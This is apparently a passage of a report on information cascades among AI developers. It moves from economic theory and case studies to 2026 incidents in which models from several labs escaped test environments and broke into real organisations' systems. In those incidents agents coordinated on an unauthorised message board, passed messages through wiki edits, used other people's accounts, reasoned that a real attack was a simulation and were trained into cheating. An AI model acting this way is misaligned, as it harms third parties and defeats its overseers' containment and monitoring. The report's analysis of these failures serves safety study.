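This happens because people have to guess at one another's guesses. If the public and private signals are equally precise, my best estimate of the truth gives half the weight to my private signal. My estimate of the average person's estimate gives it only a quarter, because the others have seen the public signal but not mine. When I estimate what they think the average estimate is, the weight falls to an eighth. The more of these steps I consider, the closer I get to relying on the public signal alone.

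Developers that would rather move together should therefore react more strongly to public news than its content justifies. That could help break a cascade, but it would also magnify the effect of a false alarm. Morris and Shin warn that more precise public information can leave people worse off for this reason. Economists dispute how far the warning goes. A reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information* says in its subtitle that their paper "Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con", and the original paper's formula does make the harmful case look narrow. More precise public news can do harm only if r is above 0.5 and private evidence is more than eight times as precise as the public news. A developer might know that much more about its own model than a short public report reveals. But the original paper also assumes that matching others brings no net benefit to the group, which seems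 a poor description of developers that hold back together from a dangerous release.

When the choice is simply to release or hold, the wish to match others can also make news useless, unless behaviour is near a tipping point, as in the models by Kuran from the late 1980s that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite. Suppose five developers are all releasing. Two of them would each hold if at least one other developer did, and the remaining three would need two, three and four others to hold. All five would be willing to hold together, but nobody starts. If news then persuades one of the first two to hold regardless, the rest follow in turn and all five stop. If the developer that needed two others needs three instead, the same news stops only two of the five. An outsider who saw only the releases beforehand could not have told the two industries apart.

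Some developers may prefer to do the opposite of their rivals. Morris and Shin show that people with this preference rely too much on private evidence and too little on public news. A developer that expects an alarming disclosure to make its rivals hold back may see a chance to release with less competition. If its private evidence is fairly good, the disclosure could make it keener to release.

The clearest test is an announcement of something every developer already knew. It adds no evidence about danger, so in the cascade model developers should not change course. If they do, they were waiting to know that their rivals knew it too. Briefing each company separately and in confidence would be the reverse test, because it would change what each company believes about the risk but not what it expects the others to do.

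### Test results that also reveal progress

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems. Its rivals learn that such models are dangerous, but also that the capability is achievable and that a competitor already has it.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* describes several ways in which publishing evaluation results could backfire. The results might encourage governments to start weapons programmes. The paper cites a remark about the 1940s that the most valuable secret of the nuclear bomb was that it was possible. Results published before a release might also alert rivals to the coming product, and they might then rush out their own with less time for safety work. The paper also raises a concern about developers that find themselves behind. It presents these as hazards to guard against but doesn't measure any of them.

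In the worked example, bad news with an accuracy of 0.75 lowers the third developer's estimate of safety to 0.44, which would normally stop it from releasing. But if the news also raises its loss from waiting from 0 to 0.2, the release bar drops to 0.4 and the developer releases anyway.

A developer that would otherwise hold back needs far more pressure to make it release. Before anyone has released, a developer with bad evidence puts the chance that its model is safe at 0.30, so it holds. The test result lowers that to 0.125. The developer will then release only if the result also raises its loss from waiting above 0.75, or three quarters of the loss from releasing an unsafe model. By these numbers, published test results are much more likely to leave a run of releases going than to start one. But developers also decide how long to test, and added pressure could shorten testing by a few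 weeks without changing any decision about whether to release.

A hurried rival could also undo a careful release plan. The lab in Landolt and colleagues' model has no competitors, and it weighs the benefit of giving defenders a head start against the harm of delaying the public release. With a competitor, each week of delay would presumably hurt the lab more, and the head start would end early if the competitor released a similar model to everyone. A developer that announces a dangerous capability and a limited release on the same day may therefore hurry a competitor and shorten the head start it is trying to give defenders.

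*Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that developers promptly tell one another about alignment failures, meaning cases in which a model doesn't behave as intended, while describing the model's training only in outline. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had passed some high threshold and save the details until deployment. This would reveal less about their progress, but a vaguer report is also weaker evidence of danger, so it is less likely to break a cascade.

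Researchers can check whether a disclosure sped up a race by comparing it with bad news that reveals no progress. If rivals add tests after a report of an alignment failure in an old model, but cut testing short after an equally serious report of a new capability, the capability report probably sped up the race. Developers that have just learned they are behind would likely speed up most, while the leader has little new reason to hurry.

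## Laboratory experiments and cases from medicine and aviation

According to the theory, a person in a cascade should act on evidence against it if that evidence is somewhat better. Economists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly by having students guess where a ball came from. The experimenter knows what evidence each person has, which nobody knows about AI developers. The results support the theory's account of how cascades start, but offer much less support for its account of how easily they break. Outside the laboratory, strong public news quickly changed what doctors did in 2002 and what aviation regulators did in 2019, though it is less clear that either group was in a cascade.

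### Guessing the urn

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) introduced the standard experiment. Urn A contains two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B contains two marked b and one marked a. The experimenters pick one urn at random and don't tell the six participants which. Each participant in turn privately sees one ball drawn from it, then publicly guesses which urn it is. Later participants know the earlier guesses but not which balls the earlier participants saw. A correct guess pays $2.

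A draw points to the correct urn two times out of three, so it works like the developers' private evidence in the earlier example, with p = 0.67. If the first two participants both guess A, the third should guess A whatever she draws.

Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early draws made one possible. But Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues calculate in *Fragility of information cascades* (2010) that participants followed the crowd in about 70 percent of the cases where they should have. Participants followed it more often when it was larger, although in theory its size should make no difference.

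People may also have followed others for reasons outside the theory. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested experimentally whether participants updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and found little sign that they did. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better.

The closest laboratory counterpart to a public disclosure is Anderson and Holt's second experiment, in which they drew one or two extra balls in front of everyone after the fourth guess. In 13 cases, a participant then had several draws that all contradicted the cascade, and the cascade collapsed in only five. Some of those participants may have had no reason to prefer either urn, because one public and one private draw only cancel out the two draws that a participant can infer from a cascade. Thirteen cases are also too few to estimate the rate of collapse reliably.

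### Better-informed people often follow anyway

In a harder test, some participants get much better evidence than the crowd. Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (1998) posed the question in the title of a book chapter, *Are more informed agents able to shatter information cascade in the lab?* The fullest answer comes from an experiment with 96 students in Strasbourg. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) described it in a working paper, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues later published it.

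In each session, nine students guessed in turn, with draws that were right two times out of three. Seven others watched those guesses and made their own, with draws that were right four times out of five. Nobody saw what these seven guessed. All the students knew how accurate both kinds of draw were. A correct guess earned them 10 francs, then about $1.30, and a wrong one cost them 5.

Each of the better draws carries exactly as much information as two ordinary ones, since it multiplies the odds by four and an ordinary draw multiplies them by two. A cascade in this game reveals at most two ordinary draws. To prevent ties, the experimenters also made one urn slightly more likely from the start, 55 percent against 45. A well-informed student should therefore always trust her own draw, however many people have guessed the other way.

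Well-informed students drew a ball that contradicted a cascade 107 times, but went against the crowd in only about a third of those cases. Most of the time they did so early, when the crowd's lead (the number of guesses for its urn minus the number for the other) was still small.

| Situation | Evidence against the crowd | Should the person leave? | How often people left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Holt, after two identical guesses | One ordinary draw | No | 36% |
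| Anderson and Holt, after five identical guesses | One ordinary draw | No | 20% |
| Anderson and Holt, with public draws | Own draw plus one or two public ones | Yes, or indifferent | 5 of 13 |
| Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, lead of two or three | One better draw | Yes | 24 of 40 |
| Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, lead of four or more | One better draw | Yes | 11 of 67 |

In half of the sessions, the students also estimated how likely each urn was after every guess, and they earned a little more money for accurate estimates. Their confidence should have stopped rising once a cascade began, but it kept rising about as fast as if everyone ahead had relied only on their own draw. Once the majority led by three guesses, even the well-informed students trusted the crowd more than their own contrary draw. This is very close to the naive counting in Eyster and Rabin's model.

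Kübler and Weizsäcker (2005), in *Are longer cascades more stable?*, compared games from several laboratories and found in all of them that people follow a bigger crowd more readily, as they did in Strasbourg.

### Whether following was a mistake

The well-informed students had good reason to depart from the theory. In the theory, everybody in a cascade follows it, so late guesses contain no information. In Strasbourg, about 31 percent of the ordinary participants who should have joined a cascade stuck with their own draw instead. A guess that matched the crowd was therefore weak evidence that the guesser's own draw agreed with it. The well-informed students were right 78 percent of the time, compared with the 76 percent they would have achieved if they had all followed the theory's advice. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues conclude that these cascades were stable partly because following them was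 efficient.

Followers did worse in later experiments. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) again let people with high-quality evidence watch others without being watched. When these observers saw a few identical choices that contradicted their evidence, they followed far more often than they should have, and lost so much by it that they would have done better seeing nobody's choices. March and Ziegelmeyer attribute this to errors in updating and to mistaken inferences about what the others' choices revealed.

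Whether following is a good choice presumably depends on how much the people ahead are still using their own judgment, which a follower usually can't see. In *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012) report some evidence for this. Their observers made the best choice 77 percent of the time when they watched people and 84 percent in a version with computers, whose behaviour was less uncertain. By analogy, a developer would learn more from a rival's release if it knew how that rival makes decisions, for instance from a safety framework that the rival reliably follows.

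Other research seems to show the opposite, that people copy too little. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments and looked at situations where participants would have earned more by following others against their own evidence. They did so only 44 percent of the time. The average participant gave up her own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one.

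That figure is probably too low. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, point out that Weizsäcker estimated the quality of the participants' evidence from the data, although the rules of each game state it exactly. Using the true values and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions, they found that participants followed in 60 percent of the cases where they should have, and still collected 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid. Participants needed odds of about 1.6 to one before giving up their own evidence. People lean towards their own evidence in both analyses, but the estimates of how much money they lose by doing so differ.

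Both errors can occur in the same experiment. People with ordinary evidence are slow to join a small crowd, and people with good evidence are slow to leave a large one. If AI developers behave like this, a deployment cascade would start later than in the worked example and become harder to break with each release. A disclosure would then help most after two or three releases, whereas in the theory it works just as well after a hundred.

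Some evidence is encouraging. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues review a 2007 experiment in which 20 or 40 people guessed in turn. Participants with contrary evidence eventually broke almost all the cascades, and when they broke a wrong one, the next was usually right. But a cascade of a dozen identical guesses had less than a 10 percent chance of collapsing, and a handful of AI developers may not make enough decisions for such corrections to happen. In another experiment they review, participants had to pay for their private draw, and many more bought one than the theory predicts. Developers might similarly keep testing their models during a cascade, and would then still have private evidence when bad news arrived.

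Most of these experiments show participants every earlier choice, whereas AI developers see their rivals' releases but rarely hear about the models their rivals shelve. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck study a similar situation in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. Their participants decide whether to invest. They know how many people before them invested, but not how many declined or where they are in the queue. In theory, nobody in this game should get stuck in a cascade of not investing, but participants did. A period without releases might therefore discourage developers from releasing a model even if their own tests look good.

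Students guessing urns may also not behave like executives. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) had professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade play a similar game and found that they judged the quality of public signals better than students did. Experience may help, then, at least with a familiar kind of problem. The larger difference between the urn game and executives' decisions is that the game involves no competitive pressure. Most of the Strasbourg students still ignored better evidence once the crowd was large, even without that pressure and with arithmetic they could do in whole numbers.

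### Hormone therapy after July 2002

Bikhchandani and colleagues mention the rise and fall of surgical fashions as a possible example of a cascade in medicine, because doctors rely on their colleagues' practices.

In the late 1990s about 15 million American women a year were taking hormones after menopause. Doctors prescribed them for symptoms such as hot flushes, but many doctors also hoped they would prevent heart disease. Observational studies seemed to support this, since women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks. The Women's Health Initiative, a research programme funded by the US government, tested the idea by randomly assigning 16,608 women to a pill combining oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. In July 2002 the researchers stopped this trial early because the risks exceeded the benefits. For every 10,000 women taking the pill for a year, there were about eight more invasive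 breast cancers, eight more strokes and seven more heart attacks or other coronary events than in the placebo group.

Prescriptions started falling almost at once. Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004), in *National Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, found that prescriptions for Prempro, the combined pill used in the trial, fell 66 percent between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003, while those for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen, fell 33 percent. Total hormone prescriptions had been about 90 million a year and were projected to fall to 57 million in 2003.

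A smaller trial in 1998 had much less effect. It found that the same combination gave no overall protection to women with heart disease. Haas and colleagues (2004), in *Changes in the Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy after the Publication of Clinical Trial Results*, followed women who had mammograms in San Francisco. Their hormone use had been rising by about 1 percent a quarter. It fell by about 1 percent a quarter after the 1998 trial and by 18 percent a quarter after July 2002. Doctors could assume that the earlier result didn't apply to healthy patients, but the later trial had studied women much like them.

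In one respect this fits the cascade theory well. No doctor could notice eight extra cancers among 10,000 women in her own practice, so her private evidence was almost worthless and a large trial easily outweighed it. In the worked example's terms, news like this should reverse a cascade, not just reopen it. But doctors had also read the same observational studies and guidelines and heard the same sales pitches, so they had not simply been copying one another. This looks more like a whole profession relying on one misleading public report, which better public evidence would correct with or without a cascade. The fall also includes patients who stopped taking the pills on their own after seeing the news.

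The difference between the two drugs is probably the most useful detail for AI. A separate trial of oestrogen alone was still running in 2002, so the news did not directly concern Premarin. Doctors and patients still applied it to Premarin, but about half as strongly. When a rival's model causes an incident, developers also have to judge whether the news applies to their own model, and they have a commercial reason to decide that their model is different.

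This is one reason why findings about doctors may not apply to developers. Another is that a developer that holds back a model may lose customers, while a doctor who stops prescribing a pill usually keeps the patient. AI also has no equivalent of the trial itself. Nobody randomly assigns thousands of people to live with or without a new model for five years, and developers would replace the model several times before such a study finished.

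### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators are closer in number to AI developers, and they watch one another closely. On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Regulators left the aircraft in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, ordered airlines to tell pilots what to do if a faulty sensor caused the nose to pitch down, while Boeing worked on a software fix.

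In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, at a congressional hearing.

On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on March 12. Britain's regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder.

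The FAA held out that day, saying that its own review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft and that other authorities had provided no data to justify it. This is how a regulator should reason under the theory, since another regulator's order is only as good as the evidence behind it. On March 13 Canada grounded the MAX, citing satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA followed within hours, citing the same data and new evidence from the crash site. The whole sequence took three days.

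It took two crashes to do this. A single crash of a new aircraft could be due to bad luck or poor maintenance, but two in five months, both soon after take-off, are much more likely if the design is at fault. The second crash was therefore a nearly independent piece of bad news, which is needed, according to the theory, when one piece is too weak.

It is harder to tell how much the regulators learned from one another. All of them had seen the same two crashes, so they might have reached the same decision separately. They also had reputations to protect, since the last regulator still allowing the aircraft to fly would have taken the blame for a third crash. China's order may have shown only that China had a lower threshold for grounding. Britain acted before it had the flight data, which could reflect either copying or ordinary caution.

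The clearer sign of a cascade comes from comparing regulators' decisions before the crashes with those after the grounding. When the MAX entered service in 2017, regulators elsewhere had largely accepted the FAA's certification instead of repeating its work. When deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again, they used their own evidence and reached decisions at different times, as one would expect after a cascade reopens. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, but the European regulator carried out its own review and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

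AI developers would probably respond less strongly to comparable news than aviation regulators did. Regulators don't compete for passengers, and Boeing and the airlines paid most of the cost of the grounding. If anything, regulators were under pressure to ground the plane when others did. They were also all judging the same aircraft, so a crash in Ethiopia was direct evidence about planes in Canada. An incident with one developer's model is weaker evidence about another's, and few AI incidents are as visible or as clearly a failure as a plane crash.

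## Incidents in products and in testing

AI products have embarrassed their makers in public several times since 2023. The makers usually fixed the problem within days, and their rivals went on releasing models. An accident in testing had a much stronger effect in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins it had missed for months.

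### Four product failures

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. A year later, Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers when users asked for pictures of German troops in 1943. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users so heavily that it praised plainly bad decisions. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X.

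| Incident | What the maker did | What rivals visibly did | A notable release soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Limited the length of conversations a day after the *Times* article | Google also limited conversations when it opened its chatbot Bard in March | GPT-4 and the first Claude, 26 days after the article |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Stopped generating people on February 22, resumed in August | Nothing known; reporters soon got similar pictures from Meta's generator | Claude 3, 11 days after Google's pause |
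| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Began withdrawing it after three days | Nothing known | A new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 days after the withdrawal began |
| Grok posts, July 2025 | Deleted posts and suspended text replies | Nothing known | xAI's own Grok 4, a day later |

Google may have learned from Bing's trouble with long conversations when it limited Bard conversations, but it didn't name Bing as the reason. Three days after Grok's posts, OpenAI delayed a model that anyone would be able to download, though the timing was probably a coincidence. OpenAI said the model needed more safety tests and didn't mention Grok. It also had a good reason of its own to delay, because a developer can't take back a model once people have copied it.

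The theory predicts weak reactions here. Google had tuned its image generator to show a range of people and overlooked the cases where that made no sense. xAI blamed a faulty change to Grok's instructions. Mistakes like these reveal little about whether other companies' models are dangerous, so in the worked example they would count as bad news of low accuracy. Rivals could also check their own products for the same fault by typing in a few questions. The quick releases that followed are therefore poor evidence for or against a deployment cascade.

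In the GPT-4o case, some of OpenAI's expert testers told the company before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its measurements and a trial with users looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a launch in future. A developer can evidently discount its own private evidence even when its rivals' releases don't influence it.

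### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability without the safeguards it puts on its products. The models reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI thought it had sealed off, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

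A month later, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems.

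OpenAI had held some of the evidence for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the board again, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, then restarted the tests because the people handling the outage didn't understand what the agents had been doing. Another alert on July 19 led to a full investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

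In the worked example, each developer knows its private evidence, but OpenAI's evidence was scattered among several teams. A disclosure can therefore help a company by giving someone senior a reason to ask every team what it has seen, a benefit the theory leaves out.

OpenAI also had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

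Between July 16 and July 21, developers knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose it was. Any of them could have checked whether it was theirs, but no rival of OpenAI is known to have done so in those five days. OpenAI says its own alert started its investigation. Most readers of the first announcement presumably assumed that criminals were misusing a model, which is a different danger from a model leaving its developer's own test. Once OpenAI named its models, the news was about testing, which every leading developer does routinely.

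### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began its search on July 23 and had found the three break-ins by the next day. They involved three different models and six of the 141,006 test runs. Four of those runs hit the same organisation. On July 27 Anthropic told the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it had been using. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 and urged other developers to do similar reviews. The two organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

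In all three cases, Anthropic had asked Claude to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. It had told Claude there was no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, there was. In the most serious case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Claude published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran within about an hour. In the remaining case, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

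Anthropic explained why it had missed these break-ins, the earliest from April, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss something that happened in only six of 141,006 runs. A random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance.

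Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, and OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to read all of it. This fits the earlier point that bad news can make a test worth running again. But Anthropic described an oversight in a security programme that had concentrated on other things, and never suggested that it had neglected its records because rivals were releasing models. The episode is good evidence that a disclosure can make a rival examine its private evidence, but much weaker evidence that a deployment cascade had stopped it from doing so before.

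The disclosure was hard to ignore for three reasons. The victim had confirmed the break-in, so nobody needed to wonder whether OpenAI was exaggerating. Anthropic ran the same kind of test, and checking was quick, at least for a company that had kept its transcripts.

Anthropic may also have worried that somebody else would find the break-ins first. Both companies were preparing stock market listings expected to value each at more than $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026). An undisclosed break-in could have become a serious problem for investors, though outsiders can't tell how much this mattered. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher Nolan interviewed, found the review encouraging but was concerned that nobody seemed to have been watching the tests in real time.

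### How Anthropic distinguished its case from OpenAI's

In its July report, Anthropic stressed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had found its own by looking for them, before the victims noticed. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Claude had used a connection that people had left open by mistake. Anthropic therefore blamed the test setup more than the models' behaviour. It also pointed out that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. Axios corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to make clear that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped".

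These differences are real, but a developer has an interest in finding them. Some of Anthropic's findings were also unfavourable to the company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

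By August 31, Anthropic had changed its emphasis and attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. So it took Anthropic a month and more analysis to accept that its case had more in common with OpenAI's than it had first thought.

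The details of OpenAI's case had already persuaded Anthropic to strengthen the containment of its own tests as well, although Claude had not needed to break out of a test environment. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to probe or leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to rules such as cutting off internet access by default and checking that each task is solvable. On the four-step scale, these measures are a change to safeguards. Both companies also paused some training.

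OpenAI's account helped Anthropic produce new evidence. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then tested it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic put through the same simulations behaved as badly. Anthropic designed the simulations and was judging its own products, so that comparison deserves some caution.

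OpenAI had reached a similar diagnosis of its own incident. Training had rewarded its models for cheating, and they rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When two developers trace bad behaviour to the same flaw in training, others that train their models in similar ways have more reason to worry. Details like these help rivals judge whether they face the same danger better than a bare announcement would.

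Neither company treated the incidents as a reason to withdraw models already on sale. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also said no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The July disclosures were strong evidence about how developers test models but much weaker evidence about what happens when customers use them, so a developer could believe everything in them and still think its next release was acceptably safe.

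### Meta and Google heard from a contractor

Irregular tested models for several developers and notified all those affected in late July. On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation during an Irregular test. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

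The news site The Information reported Meta's incident before Meta did, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts, but none seems to have appeared. Meta had launched its first coding agent that same week.

Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, again during a test run by Irregular. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), but confirmed them only on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a dated log of such incidents, quotes Google as saying it hadn't disclosed them because the model had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time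 as soon as it determined that the target was real. Google said that it had contacted the companies and worked with Irregular to change the tests, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

Google's seven weeks of silence were weak evidence that its models were unaffected. Suppose an outsider in August knew that Irregular had the same problem with three other developers' models, and thought there was a 60 percent chance that Google's were affected too. If Google would keep quiet about a break-in half the time, its silence lowers that probability only to 43 percent.

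Neither Meta nor Google appears to have said whether it searched its own records after July 21, so Anthropic is the only rival known to have started a review because of OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure still reached Meta and Google indirectly. It led Anthropic to search its records, the search exposed the fault at Irregular, and Irregular then told its other clients. A shared contractor can evidently spread private evidence faster than its clients would, because it can write to all of them without deciding whether to tell the public.

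One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the labs think about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but if the claim is true, other developers may have re-examined their records without announcing it.

OpenAI reported in early August that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test. This brought the number of developers affected to four, with Anthropic, Meta and Google. The same faulty set-up had given all their models access to the internet, so the four cases are closer to one piece of evidence about the security of tests. The models' behaviour once they were online is more nearly independent evidence, because each developer trains its own models. Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company,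 and Opus 4.7 did not. A developer that had never used Irregular could reasonably have learned little about its own test security from these cases, but it should have become more doubtful that its models would stop by themselves.

### What came out in September and October

OpenAI's own review kept finding more incidents. On July 28, the company reported that its models had used other people's accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. Soon afterwards, CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* cited Reuters on further cases the company was investigating. By September, however, much of the news about OpenAI came from outside the company.

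| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta: one break-in | Not stated | August 5 | The press, then Meta |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From mid-May | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
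| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Mid-September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | January | September | Anthropic |
| Google: three break-ins | May | September 18 | The press, then Google |
| OpenAI: Wikimedia sites | From May | Early October | The Wikimedia Foundation |
| Anthropic: visa forms and other websites | Not stated | October 9 | Anthropic; the press named the visa site |

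OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the German programming wiki to pass messages to one another. OpenAI had known for weeks. It said it had kept quiet because the case was similar to those it had already shared, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue*. Researchers soon traced the agents to at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Reuters had counted ten, and its reporting suggested that the activity was closer to spam than to hacking, as ITPro noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Three of the researchers behind the wiki report also uncovered the more serious attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

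The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. It found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Possible victims can therefore re-examine their records after a disclosure, as rivals can. They may be better placed than rivals to report what they find, since they have no product to protect. But developers can't rely on them to notice everything, since neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted had done so.

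An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. In October, an OpenAI executive said the company had since added monitoring that let staff stop training immediately if a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions on real websites. They included 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department site, which *The New York Times* identified from its own sources. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

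Anthropic's first review caught three of the four break-ins now known but missed the fourth, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out an incident. Suppose a developer thinks it is equally likely to have had one such incident or none, and that a search has a 75 percent chance of catching it. If the search finds nothing, there is still a 20 percent chance that it missed an incident. Four cases are far too few to establish the detection rate, and Anthropic's later search was much wider. Even so, a rival that looked once in July and found nothing had reason to look again in September.

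OpenAI's reason for keeping quiet about the wiki is sensible for a single case, since a near-repeat of a public incident is less informative than the original. But if developers report only the first incident of each kind, or leave out those they consider harmless, as Google did, their rivals can't learn how common such incidents are. Initial counts also tended to be too low. The attack on Hugging Face turned out to involve hundreds of agents, and Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four. Rivals would do well to treat a developer's initial count as a minimum.

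In September OpenAI was working on a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure has its limits.

Publishing an incident also exposes a developer to legal and commercial risk. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and that security now mattered more when businesses chose suppliers. Google avoided some of this attention for seven weeks by saying nothing. If customers and prosecutors treat developers that report incidents early more harshly than those that wait until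 a journalist asks, rivals will get less of the kind of news that prompted Anthropic's search.

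## Published results of dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates what a model could do, usually before anyone outside the company has used it. Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made four major announcements of such results, each with new safeguards or a restricted release. Rivals mostly later released models of similar ability, often with similar safeguards. No rival is known to have said that it held back a model because of a competitor's test results.

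### From a test score to a decision

A safety framework lists the dangers a developer watches for and sets thresholds for each, based on what a model could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds for each. In biology, a model is "High" if it could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon, and "Critical" if it could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

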